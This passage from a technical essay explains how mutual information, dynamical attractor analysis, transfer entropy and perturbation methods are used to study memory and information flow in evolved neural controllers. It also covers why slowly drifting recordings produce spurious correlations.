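To find out what a unit reveals about the first object at time $t$, analysts run many trials with different sizes and compare the unit's output at that same moment in each. If $C$ is the first object's size and $N_t$ the unit's output at time $t$, the mutual information is

$$I(C;N_t) = \sum_{c,n} p_t(c,n)\log_2\frac{p_t(c,n)}{p(c)\,p_t(n)}$$

where $p_t(c,n)$ is the fraction of trials in which the first size is $c$ and the unit's output at time $t$ is $n$. Repeating this for every $t$ gives a curve. The same calculation works for the relative size $D$, which records whether the second object is the smaller one.

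In a made-up version of the task, the first object has a size of 20, 30, 40 or 50, and the second is 10 larger or 10 smaller. All eight combinations are equally likely. One unit might behave as follows:

| Moment | The unit's output | Bits about the first size | Bits about the relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first object | The same in every trial | 0 | 0 |
| First object falling | Different for each size | 2 | 0 |
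| Gap between objects | One value for 20 and 30, another for 40 and 50 | 1 | 0 |
| After the comparison | One value if the second object is smaller, another if it is larger | 0 | 1 |

Only 1 bit of information about the first size remains after the gap, but that is enough to make the comparison. If the second object has size 30, the first must have been 20 or 40, and if the second has size 40, the first must have been 30 or 50. In both cases, the unit distinguishes the two possible first sizes. Any other second size determines the answer by itself. A single information value for the whole trial would not show the change from storing a size to storing a decision.

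Beer and Williams plotted curves of this kind for their agent. While the first object fell, they traced how much information each hidden unit carried about its size, and which units still carried that information at the end. While the second object fell, they traced a unit's information about the relative size.

The curves depend on both the agent and the trials. A CTRNN without noise always responds the same way to the same inputs from the same starting state, so all the variation comes from the sizes the experimenter chooses. If both sizes came from the same range, a large first object would make a smaller second one likely. A unit that held only the first size would then carry some information about the right response before the second object appeared.

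Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015), in *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, applied the method to evolved models of the circuit that steers a nematode worm towards salt. They disconnected the circuit from its surroundings and exposed it to 2,200 different changes in salt concentration. They sorted each unit's output into 50 bins and expressed its information about the changes as a share of their entropy. After a sudden step in concentration, the neck began to respond within 0.16 seconds. The sensory neurons held information about the step for 1.9 seconds, and the rest of the model held it for longer.

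When the concentration changed at a constant rate, the first layer of units behind the sensors kept 80.2 percent of the information, the second kept 76.3 percent, and the angle of the neck kept 48.4 percent on average. These percentages depend on the bins, but the overall pattern was the same with 20 to 200 bins. It was also similar across the evolved models, although their parameters varied widely. An analysis of a single agent, like Beer and Williams's, can't show whether a pattern is shared across models.

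Mutual information averages over all stimuli, so it can't reveal which ones a unit distinguishes. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore also calculated the information about each particular stimulus $s$:

$$I(S=s;N) = \sum_n p(n \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s \mid n)}{p(s)}$$

Averaging this over all stimuli gives the mutual information. One of the model's sensory neurons responds only to increases in salt, but it also provides 1 bit about a decrease, because its silence rules out half of the possible changes.

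A network can hold a lot of information at one moment without having evolved to do so. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) refers to earlier work by Candadai and Eduardo Izquierdo on where such information comes from. That work included 100 three-unit networks evolved to compare two magnitudes without a body. Each network received the first magnitude for 5 units of time, nothing for the next 10, then the second magnitude for 5. The second was always one step above or below the first, so the first gave information about the second. While the first was present, 100 random networks that could not do the task held as much information about the second magnitude as the evolved ones did. By the end of the gap, the random networks had tended to lose this information while the evolved ones still held it, so of these two moments, only the later one gives evidence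 of an evolved memory.

### Trajectories that separate

The dynamical account follows the agent through individual trials. The activations of all the units at a given moment make up the network's state, and the sequence of states over a trial is its trajectory. If the inputs stayed fixed, the network would often settle into a stable state, called an attractor. In a behaving agent the inputs keep changing, so the network may never reach one. Beer and Williams therefore used a quasistatic approximation, in which they took the sensory input at each moment, treated it as fixed, and worked out which attractors the network would have under that input.

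Early in the second object's fall, the network had one attractor, and every trajectory was heading for it. Later it had two, and the trajectories split into a bundle that led to catching the object and one that led to avoiding it. A change like this in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation. The first object influences the outcome through the state it leaves the network in, and the second through sensor input that changes the attractors while the network is still moving towards them.

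A single unit that excites itself is enough to show how this can work. Suppose its activation $y$ obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{8}{1+e^{-y}} + I - y$$

When the input $I$ is −6, the only attractor is close to −6. When $I$ is −4, there are two, at about 3.8 and −3.8, and the unit goes to the one on its side of zero. Suppose a large first object leaves the unit at 3, a small one leaves it at 1, and the second object first gives an input of −6. After one unit of time, the unit has fallen to about 1.9 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. If the input now rises to −4, the first case ends at 3.8 and the second at −3.8. If the input rose much later, both cases would be below zero by then and would end at −3.8. The outcome depends on where the unit is when the second attractor appears, even though the unit has not settled by then.

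### How the two accounts fit together

In that example, the unit's value at first shows which of the two objects fell first, which is 1 bit of information if they were equally likely. If the input stays at −6, the two trajectories converge until no measurement with finite precision can recover the bit. If the input rises soon enough, the trajectories move apart and the bit remains easy to read. Beer and Williams found a similar pattern in their agent, where one unit provided the most information about relative size while the catching and avoiding trajectories were furthest apart.

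Even so, neither account reduces to the other. Mutual information is defined only across many trials, so changing the mix of sizes can alter it without altering the trajectory of any single trial. The information curves show which difference in the world a unit reflects and when, but not the mechanism that preserves this information. The dynamical account describes that mechanism, but it can be related to size only after someone labels the trajectories with the sizes that produced them. Its attractors are also partly hypothetical, since they describe what would happen if the world stopped changing.

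### Memory in the agent's position

Evolution can also solve the task by using the body. Beer reports that some agents evolved largely disembodied strategies and others strongly embodied ones. Candadai describes agents from a 2008 study by Williams and colleagues that moved away from the first object, far enough for their position to reflect its size. The position held nearly perfect information about the size. (Candadai attributes a memory of this kind to the 2015 agent too, but that agent watched the first object passively, and Beer and Williams traced the size through its neurons.)

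A recording of the network alone could miss this memory, as Bohm and colleagues suspected of their block-catching agents. The agent's position might even lower $R$. If the second object falls along the same line as the first, the distance the agent has moved determines which sensors the second object activates. The sensors would then carry information about the first object, which is no longer there, and conditioning on them would subtract that information from $R$.

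Near-perfect information about the first object's size in the agent's position does not prove that the agent relies on it, since the hidden units might also store the size. The swap test suggested earlier for a hidden unit also works for the position. Between the two objects, the experimenter can move the agent to where a first object of a different size would have sent it, without changing the network's state. If the agent responds as though it had seen that other object, its position was serving as the memory.

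Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, measure such outside memory by how much internal capacity it saves. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller according to the rewards it receives, and did not evolve. The researchers define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, as a folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. They prove that a history $H$ containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming any less informative about the next one:

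$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H')$$

Here $H'$ is the shortened history and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. In the experiments, agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. One simple kind of agent collected more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action when it could see the shortest path to the goal than with 64 weights and no visible path.

That comparison is weak evidence of memory, since an agent can follow a ready-made path to a goal it has never visited. Another of their experiments, in which the path formed as the agent moved about, is closer to the case of the agents that stored a size in their position. The method would also work with evolved agents. An experimenter could find the smallest network that solves the size comparison when the agent is free to move while the first object is presented, and the smallest that solves it when the agent has to stay still.

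### Inputs that start with the agent's own movement

When an agent can move, a correlation between a sensor and a hidden unit may run from the unit to the sensor. The equations for Beer's earlier agent, which caught circles and avoided diamonds, show the loop. The horizontal position $x$ of the object relative to the agent changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,(o_{13} - o_{14})$$

where $o_{13}$ and $o_{14}$ are the outputs of the two motor units. The input to each of the seven distance sensors is in turn a function of $x$. If a hidden unit makes the agent sweep from side to side, the readings rise and fall with the sweep, and a log will show that the unit and the sensors share information. An analyst could easily take this for a unit that detects the object.

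Candadai and Izquierdo simulated two extremes, one in which the network drives the environment and one in which the environment drives the network. In one set of 100 simulations, evolved networks generated their own rhythm and drove the environment with it, but received no input from the environment. In the other, random networks received recordings of those environments and had no effect on them. Networks in both sets held similar amounts of information about what the environment would do next. The researchers could tell the two sets apart only by following the information over time and separating what came from the network's past from what came from the environment's past. Even then, the difference was visible only briefly, before the network and environment synchronized.

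For a more direct test, the experimenter can break the loop by disconnecting the motors and feeding the sensors a recording from another trial. A unit that follows the recording is responding to its input, while a unit that keeps its own rhythm was probably producing the movement. A recording from the same trial would work only if the network started in a different state, because a noiseless network with the same inputs and starting state would repeat its original activity exactly.

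Breaking the loop can also disrupt the behaviour being studied, because an agent that identifies objects by sweeping across them may not recognise anything in a series of readings that its own movement did not produce. Izquierdo and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they disconnected their worm circuits. They kept the salt changes within the range that the model worm meets when it steers freely, and repeated the analysis with each size of change occurring as often as it does during free steering.

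### Whether these states are representations

Beer has doubts about assigning contents to hidden units, partly because the circle-catching network on its own "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The distinction arises only while the network is moving its particular body under a falling object. The dynamical analysis can explain the catch without labelling any unit a "circle detector".

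Clark's commentary on Beer's paper is *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. Clark thinks this leaves out the distinction between what an agent knows and what drives its actions, which matters in more complex agents. People sometimes read and understand a sign telling them not to flush a faulty toilet, then flush it anyway. To explain the mistake, we have to separate what they knew from the habits that made them flush. A theory that treats every neural, bodily and environmental factor in the same way can't do this. Separating judgement from action also gives misrepresentation a clear meaning, since an agent's errors about the world can then occur independently of its failures at the task. Clark accepts that judgement and action aren't separate in Beer's agent, because the same few units do both, and admits that the demand may look like changing the standard that Beer's analysis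 has to meet.

The size-comparing agent is a better test case than the circle-catcher. Agents with no internal state can do well at some simple categorisation tasks, so a failure to find representations in those tasks means little. In the size comparison, some state has to carry information about the first size until the second object appears. If an experimenter replaced that state with the one left by a larger object, and the agent then skilfully caught an object it should have avoided, it would be natural to say that the agent had the first size wrong. Beer could reply, also correctly, that the experimenter had merely put the system on another trajectory. Meeting Clark's stronger demand would require examining trials in which the agent fails. If some part of the network still indicated the correct relative size while the agent moved the wrong way, there would be at least a simple gap between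 judgement and action.

Smooth equations don't rule out separate steps. This matters for an older argument against representations, which appeals to the form of the equations. In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that a steam engine's governor does not represent the engine's speed, because its spinning arms respond to the speed and change it at the same time, in a smooth process with no separate steps that could count as computations. In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer analysed evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and relearn it whenever the pairing changed. They sampled the state of a three-neuron network at the end of each smell and each reward or penalty. The states fell into distinct clusters, and the transitions between them formed a finite state machine, a small set of states with fixed rules for passing from one to another. The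 researchers added that the machine only summarised the circuit's normal operation and was not equivalent to its dynamics.

Finding a representation in one agent would not show that the task requires one. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, draw on Beer's method to make a related point about active materials, whose parts use energy to move. If such a material does something that people thought required internal representations, they were wrong, whether or not the material counts as cognitive. The agents that stored a size in their position are a similar case, because the task seems to require a memory inside the network. On Clark's view, people can represent a number with their fingers as well as with their brains, so the position could still count as a representation.

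## Testing transfer entropy on evolved circuits whose wiring is known

The analyses of the block-catching and size-comparing agents show what information a unit holds and when, but not which other unit it came from. Researchers often trace such routes with transfer entropy, which, unlike mutual information, has a direction. The results are hard to check in most animals because there is no complete wiring diagram, but a Markov Brain's genome specifies every connection. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) therefore evolved Markov Brains for two tasks and compared the links inferred from transfer entropy with the actual connections (*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*).

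### Predicting one unit from another's past

The transfer entropy from unit $X$ to unit $Y$ is the uncertainty about $Y$'s next value that $X$'s recent values remove once $Y$'s own recent values are known:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(Y_{t+1};X_t^{(k)} \mid Y_t^{(l)}) = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t^{(l)}) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t^{(l)},X_t^{(k)})$$

Here $X_t^{(k)}$ stands for the last $k$ values of $X$ up to time $t$, and $Y_t^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ values of $Y$.

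Schreiber proposed transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) because two series with a similar history can share information without exchanging any. He simulated a row of 100 sites in which each site influenced only the next one. At one strength of influence, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then had 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them was zero because each site's last value already determined its next value. At every strength he tried, transfer entropy against the direction of influence was indistinguishable from zero.

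Granger causality, an older method from econometrics, applies the same idea to linear predictions. If $\varepsilon$ is the error of a linear prediction from $Y$'s past alone, and $\varepsilon'$ the error once the prediction also uses $X$'s past, then

$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the Granger causality $F$ is twice the transfer entropy when the variables are jointly Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. For other distributions, transfer entropy can detect dependences that a linear prediction misses. Barnett and colleagues add that one can identify a system's physical causes unambiguously only by perturbing it.

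### How logic gates affect the measure

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives two short examples in which transfer entropy misleads. In one, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, each is on half the time, and $Z$'s next value is $X$ XOR $Y$. As in the earlier XOR example, neither input alone gives any information about the output, so the transfer entropy from each to $Z$ is zero, even though together they determine $Z$'s next value.

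Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did the calculation for all 16 gates with two inputs and one output. An AND gate turns $Z$ on only when both inputs are on, which happens a quarter of the time, so $Z$ has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If $X$ is off, $Z$ must be off, and if $X$ is on, $Z$ depends on $Y$ and has 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the transfer entropy from $X$ is 0.31 bits. The transfer entropies from the two inputs add up to 0.62 bits, 0.19 bits less than the output's entropy.

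| Gate | Output entropy (bits) | Transfer entropy from $X$ | Transfer entropy from $Y$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of $X$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND, OR and their variants (eight gates) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR and its inverse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shortfall disappears if we measure the second input's contribution given the first:

$$H(Z_{t+1}) = T_{Y\to Z} + T_{X\to Z \mid Y}$$

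For AND this gives 0.31 + 0.5 bits, and for XOR 0 + 1. An anonymous reviewer of Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's paper objected that neuroscientists already knew this, and that nobody should expect the separate scores to add up to the total. An analyst who only wants to know which links exist can still detect them in an AND gate, because 0.31 bits is above zero. XOR and its inverse are the only gates where a link scores zero.

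In the other example, $Z$ feeds back into itself, and its next value is $Y$ XOR $Z$. Transfer entropy takes $Z$'s past as given, so the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $Z$ is the full 1 bit, although $Y$ on its own predicts nothing. If we take $Y$ as given instead, the full bit comes from $Z$'s past. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but they conclude that the bit belongs to neither source alone and that transfer entropy overstates the flow from $Y$. The link from $Y$ is real, so the error is only in the amount of information. Linear Granger causality would miss the link, because neither $Y$ nor $Z$ correlates with the next value of $Z$.

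Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also calculated a score of 0.5 bits from $Y$ when the feedback runs through an AND gate, assuming that both inputs are on half the time. That assumption can't keep holding, because a unit that computes the AND of itself and another unit stays off once it turns off.

### Circuits for detecting motion and locating sounds

How much these problems matter depends on how often evolution uses such gates. Each of Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's Markov Brains has 16 binary units connected by two-input gates. In the motion task, two neighbouring light sensors receive a pattern at each of two consecutive steps. Three of the 16 possible sequences count as motion in one direction, three as motion in the other and ten as no motion. In the sound task, a sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the Brain has to turn on one of five output units to indicate the sound's direction.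 These Brains classify their inputs but don't move, so they have none of the loops between movement and sensing that complicate recordings of the size-comparing agent.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami ran evolution 100 times for each task, with 10,000 generations per run. The best Brain was perfect in 98 runs of the motion task and 71 of the sound task. To find out which gates mattered, they removed each gate in turn and retested the Brain. Performance fell for an average of 5.23 of 7.92 gates in the motion task and 7.13 of 9.14 in the sound task.

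Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then added up the values in the gate table for these essential gates. By this estimate, transfer entropy would correctly account for 3.31 bits per Brain and misjudge 1.33 in the motion task, and would correctly account for 3.95 and misjudge 2.39 in the sound task. The estimate assumes that every gate receives independent inputs that are on half the time, which is rarely true inside a circuit. In their 2019 preprint, they called the misjudged amounts lower bounds. The reviewer pointed out that less varied inputs could make the error arbitrarily small, and in the published paper they call the estimate crude.

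XOR itself does evolve. Bohm and colleagues, whose Brains used it to delay a bit, describe the method as "not rare" in their results.

### Few of the detected links were real

For a more direct test, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded all the units of each perfect Brain while it did its task. They calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of units, using one past step of each, and counted any value above zero as a link.

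They compared these links with a map of which units really influence which. The wiring alone doesn't show this, because a gate's output may not depend on every input, and several gates can write to the same unit. So they computed the Brain's response to all 65,536 possible states of its 16 units and removed the connections that never make a difference.

| Average per Brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
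|---|---|---|
| Real links detected (hits) | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links detected (false alarms) | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Hit rate: share of real links detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False-alarm rate: share of unlinked pairs detected as links | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of detected links that were real | 26% | 18% |

The hit and false-alarm rates look respectable, yet roughly three in four detected links were false in the motion task, and more than four in five in the sound task. This is because real links are rare. Sixteen units form 256 ordered pairs, counting each unit's pairing with itself, and the hit rates imply that only about 9 of these pairs were really linked in the motion task and 13 in the sound task. A small percentage of the other 240 or so is still more than most of 9 or 13. If $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are really linked, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share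 of detected links that are real is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

If half of all pairs were linked and the rates stayed the same, 90% of the detected links would be real in the motion task and 81% in the sound task. That share falls in larger networks if each unit keeps the same number of inputs, because the number of pairs then grows faster than the number of links. In a network of 160 units with 93 real links, the rates from the motion task would produce about 68 hits and nearly 2,000 false alarms.

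The detected links are still right more often than random guesses, of which only about 4% would be right in the motion task and 5% in the sound task. But the false-alarm rates understate the problem, because many units never changed. A unit that stays off has zero transfer entropy to and from every other unit, so it can't produce a false alarm. Each gate writes to a single unit, so an average motion detector, with eight gates and two sensors, had at most about ten units that could change. Among units that could change, the false-alarm rates must have been at least roughly 20% in the motion task and 39% in the sound task.

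The results also depend on the map, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami call approximate. The reviewer noticed that an earlier version showed influences between units in separate parts of a circuit. The number of real links implied by the results fell between the preprint and the published paper, from 19 to 9 in the motion task and from 27 to 13 in the sound task.

### Where the errors come from

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed links to gates that hide information in joint inputs. An XOR gate can hide a link completely, but an AND gate hides only part of the information when its inputs vary freely, so it should still score above zero. However, some links may have scored zero because the recordings never included the states in which they matter. The map covers all 65,536 states, while a Brain passes through only a few. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer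 and causal effect*, illustrate this with a short circuit that starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. An observer can't infer the link without having seen the short circuit occur near flammable material, with no other possible cause of fire. Correlation between two series can also weaken the measured link between them, as *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) reports for Gaussian series.

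False links can arise when one unit feeds two others with different delays. Suppose a sensor receives random bits and passes each one to units $A$ and $R$, and $R$ passes it to unit $B$ a step later. $B$'s next value always equals $A$'s current value, so the transfer entropy from $A$ to $B$ is 1 bit, although $A$ has no connection to $B$. Both tasks require the Brain to compare a signal with a delayed one, so arrangements like this were probably common in the evolved circuits.

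Some of the false links ran backwards, from a unit to the one that drove it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that periodic activity was responsible, and the reviewer blamed the use of only one past step. The two can combine. Suppose a sensor repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, and a unit copies it with a delay of one step. The sensor's current value doesn't determine its next one, since a 0 is followed equally often by a 1 and by another 0. But the copy holds the sensor's previous value, and the two values together determine the next. Transfer entropy from the copy to the sensor is therefore 1 bit, even though the sensor drives the copy. If we include two past steps of the sensor, it falls to zero.

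The recordings were also very short. Each trial produced four snapshots, and therefore three transitions, so the 16 trials in the motion task gave 48 transitions and the five in the sound task gave 15. For two unrelated units that switch on and off at random, the estimated transfer entropy would average about 0.03 bits with 48 transitions and 0.1 bits with 15, instead of zero. Schreiber used between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and *TENDE* (2025), which introduces a newer estimator, uses 10,000 samples in all but one of its benchmark tests.

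Longer recordings would not have helped, because the trials already covered every stimulus in the task and the Brains had no randomness, so repeating a trial would produce the same record. In many recorded animals, by contrast, activity never repeats exactly, and slow drift may make unrelated recordings look connected.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to ignore weak links. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tried a range of thresholds, but raising the threshold discards real links along with false ones, and no threshold can recover a link that scored zero. False links can also score higher than real ones. In the examples above, the false link from $A$ to $B$ scores 1 bit and the real links into an AND gate score 0.31 bits each, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the false link and discard the real ones. *Causal Local States* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulation that combines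 two chaotic systems, where neither a single threshold nor a fixed number of top-scoring inputs for each variable recovered the known network.

Longer histories remove backward links like the one from the copy to its sensor. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami considered one step sufficient because a Markov Brain's next state depends only on its current one, but the reviewer pointed out that this is true of the whole Brain and not of any two units within it. Longer histories also make the data sparser. With one past step for each of two binary units, there are eight combinations of values to count. With two past steps, there are 32, and the usable transitions in the sound task fall from 15 to ten. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami warn that in circuits this small, longer histories would reduce false links but also hide more of the real ones.

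Conditioning on a third unit can remove false links and reveal hidden ones. Conditioning on $R$ removes the false link from $A$ to $B$ by reducing its transfer entropy to zero. Conditioning on one input of an XOR gate reveals the link from the other input, which then has a transfer entropy of 1 bit. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) finds that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links in tree-shaped networks.

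It is hard to choose which units to condition on. Conditioning each pair on all 14 other units would mean estimating probabilities for 131,072 combinations of values from a few dozen transitions. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest adding sources one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes most given those already chosen. This needs less data, but it can overlook an XOR gate, because neither input contributes anything until the other is included. Conditioning can also remove real links. $A$ and $R$ always have the same value, so conditioning on $A$ removes the real link from $R$ to $B$, just as conditioning on $R$ removes the false link.

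Partial information decomposition separates these cases. It divides the information that several sources provide into a part unique to each source, a redundant part that each provides, and a synergistic part that is available only from the sources together. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, show that transfer entropy is the sum of two of these parts:

$$T_{X\to Y} = \text{unique information from } X + \text{synergy of } X \text{ with } Y\text{'s past}$$

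The XOR gate with feedback is pure synergy, so crediting $Y$ with the whole bit is misleading. Williams and Beer also reanalysed a recording of a sleeping patient, in which Schreiber had found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse. They found that the effect depended entirely on the state of the patient's breathing and was strongest when chest volume was low. When two sources are redundant, as $A$ and $R$ are, the decomposition shows that the link could come from either, but it can't identify which one. Williams and Beer say that deciding between them requires an intervention.

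Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts of the decomposition. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) notes signs that the method may be incomplete for more than two sources, and Bohm and colleagues reject the definition of information that Williams and Beer's version uses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami add that the calculations may require exponentially more computation and much more data. Their reviewer wrote that the decomposition was not known to help find a network's links. A simpler option is to measure the transfer entropy from two sources jointly, which captures synergy. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) does this, and cautions that a value above zero does not establish a causal interaction.

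Bohm and colleagues avoided the decomposition by searching all 8,192 subsets of the 13 units for the smallest ones that perfectly predict each unit's next state. This search finds XOR pairs, but it also finds sets that predict a unit by coincidence. The researchers removed some of these by checking whether the wiring could support the influence, which an analyst trying to infer the wiring could not do.

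### Changing a unit instead of watching it

Lizier and Prokopenko argue that many of these difficulties come from confusing predictive transfer with causal effect. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the source helps us predict the destination. Causal effect is how much the destination would change if we changed the source. They illustrate the difference with a row of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours.

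Parts of the row settle into a repeating background pattern. There, a cell's own past predicts its next state almost perfectly, so transfer entropy from its neighbours is close to zero. But changing a neighbour's state would still change the cell, so the causal effect remains strong. Elsewhere, transfer entropy over a single step is positive between cells two places apart, although an influence can travel only one place per step.

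Where intervention is impossible, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend conditioning on all the other direct causes, and including past states only if they directly affect the destination. In their example this gave 0.521 bits, very close to the causal measure's 0.523. The method works only if the analyst knows the direct causes or can find them.

An experimenter can usually intervene on an evolved controller. For example, they can put a Markov Brain in some state, flip one unit, run a single step and see which other units change. Flipping $R$ changes $B$, while flipping $A$ does not. Flipping either input of an XOR gate always changes the output. Doing this for every unit in every state of a 16-unit Brain takes about a million single-step updates, which are quick to compute, and produces no false links. The method is equivalent to Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's check on the wiring, so anyone who has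 the controller can build a better map than transfer entropy provides. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) combines this approach with partial information decomposition by setting the sources to all their possible states equally often. This removes redundancy between the sources, such as $A$ and $R$, but not between their targets.

A map of this kind includes influences that operate only in states the Brain never enters. To find the links that matter during the task, the experimenter can restrict the flips to states that occur in the recordings. Transfer entropy also becomes more useful once the real links are known, because it can then measure how much information passes along each one in normal operation. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend establishing the causes by intervention before measuring the transfer. With an animal, or an evolved agent for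 which only the logs survive, the experimenter may have to start with transfer entropy and treat each detected link as a candidate.

It is harder to tell whether a link matters for the agent's performance, and removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing unit 0 made little difference, but cutting only that unit's connection to itself hurt performance more than cutting any other connection. The connection was inhibitory, so the unit probably disrupts the network when it can't inhibit itself, even though the network can work without the unit.

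Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed units in many combinations and averaged how much each unit's removal changed the score. The number of combinations doubles with each additional unit, so they sampled 1,000 random orders of removal instead of testing every combination. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important in the network.

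## Correlations between unrelated recordings that drift slowly

Two unconnected recordings can correlate strongly if both change slowly. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed how often such correlations can produce false positives in a standard test of what neurons encode. They studied real and simulated neurons, not evolved agents, but the same statistics apply to any slowly changing hidden unit or signal, such as a CTRNN unit with a large time constant.

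### Neurons that seemed to encode the value of an action

Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, keep track of how much reward each available action is likely to bring. To test this, they record from an animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions, while the chances of reward stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. A learning model estimates the value $Q$ that the animal gives each action. Whenever the animal chooses an action, the model moves that action's value a little towards the reward $R$ that followed:

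$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha\,(R_t - Q_t)$$

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their simulations, so a single reward changes the value only slightly. The standard test selects neurons whose spike counts correlate significantly with the value of exactly one action.

The researchers simulated a learner in this task over four blocks of trials and tested its action values against neurons unrelated to the simulation. About 10 percent of the neurons should have passed by chance, because each had two chances to pass at the 5 percent level.

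| Neurons tested | Share that "encoded" an action's value |
|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random | 42% |
| 89 neurons from the motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | 36% |
| 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats in a real learning task | 43% |

The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions. These rats were learning about rewards, but their neurons could not have encoded a simulated learner's values.

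The test also detected 42 percent of simulated neurons that did encode a value, so it could not distinguish them from neurons that drifted at random. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein report in their published answers to reviewers that action values explained more of the variance in the drifting neurons than in the genuine ones, so a larger effect is not a safeguard either. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a deliberately absurd case from 2021, in which Guido Meijer found that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

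### Why a thousand steps may be worth ten

The statistician Udny Yule explained this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Over those 46 years, the correlation was 0.95. The usual formula put the odds against getting this by chance at many millions to one, but it assumes that each year's figures are independent of the previous year's. These figures were not, because both series were falling fairly steadily.

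Yule also considered two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. In a short segment chosen at random, however, both waves are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true correlation.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a delayed copy of itself. Suppose one series has an autocorrelation of $a$ after one step, $a^2$ after two and so on, and an independent series has $b$, $b^2$ and so on. Over $n$ steps, the correlation between them varies around zero with a variance of approximately

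$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} a^k b^k\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

With independent samples the variance would be about 1 divided by their number. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent samples that would give the same variance, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

With 1,000 steps and $a = b = 0.99$, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0199 / 1.9801, or about 10. The next table shows how quickly the effective sample shrinks. Its last column gives the share of unrelated pairs that would appear significantly correlated at the 5 percent level if the analyst treated all 1,000 steps as independent.

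| $a$ and $b$ | Effective samples | Typical size (standard deviation) of a chance correlation | Unrelated pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.04 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.32 | 84% |

A unit in a simulated agent can easily have an autocorrelation of 0.99. This is roughly the value for a unit that receives random input and has a time constant 100 times the recording step. Logging the same episode twice as often gives 2,000 steps but raises the autocorrelation to 0.995, so the effective sample size is still 10. Recording for ten times as long would increase that to 100.

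If either $a$ or $b$ is zero, the formula gives all 1,000 samples. The error therefore occurs only when both series change slowly, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out.

The formula can overestimate the number of effective samples when fast noise hides a slow drift. Suppose noise reduces one unit's autocorrelation to 0.2 × 0.99$^k$ after $k$ steps, while the other series still has 0.99$^k$. The first unit's autocorrelation after one step is then 0.198, for which the formula gives 672 effective samples. Adding up the products of the two autocorrelations at every delay gives 48.

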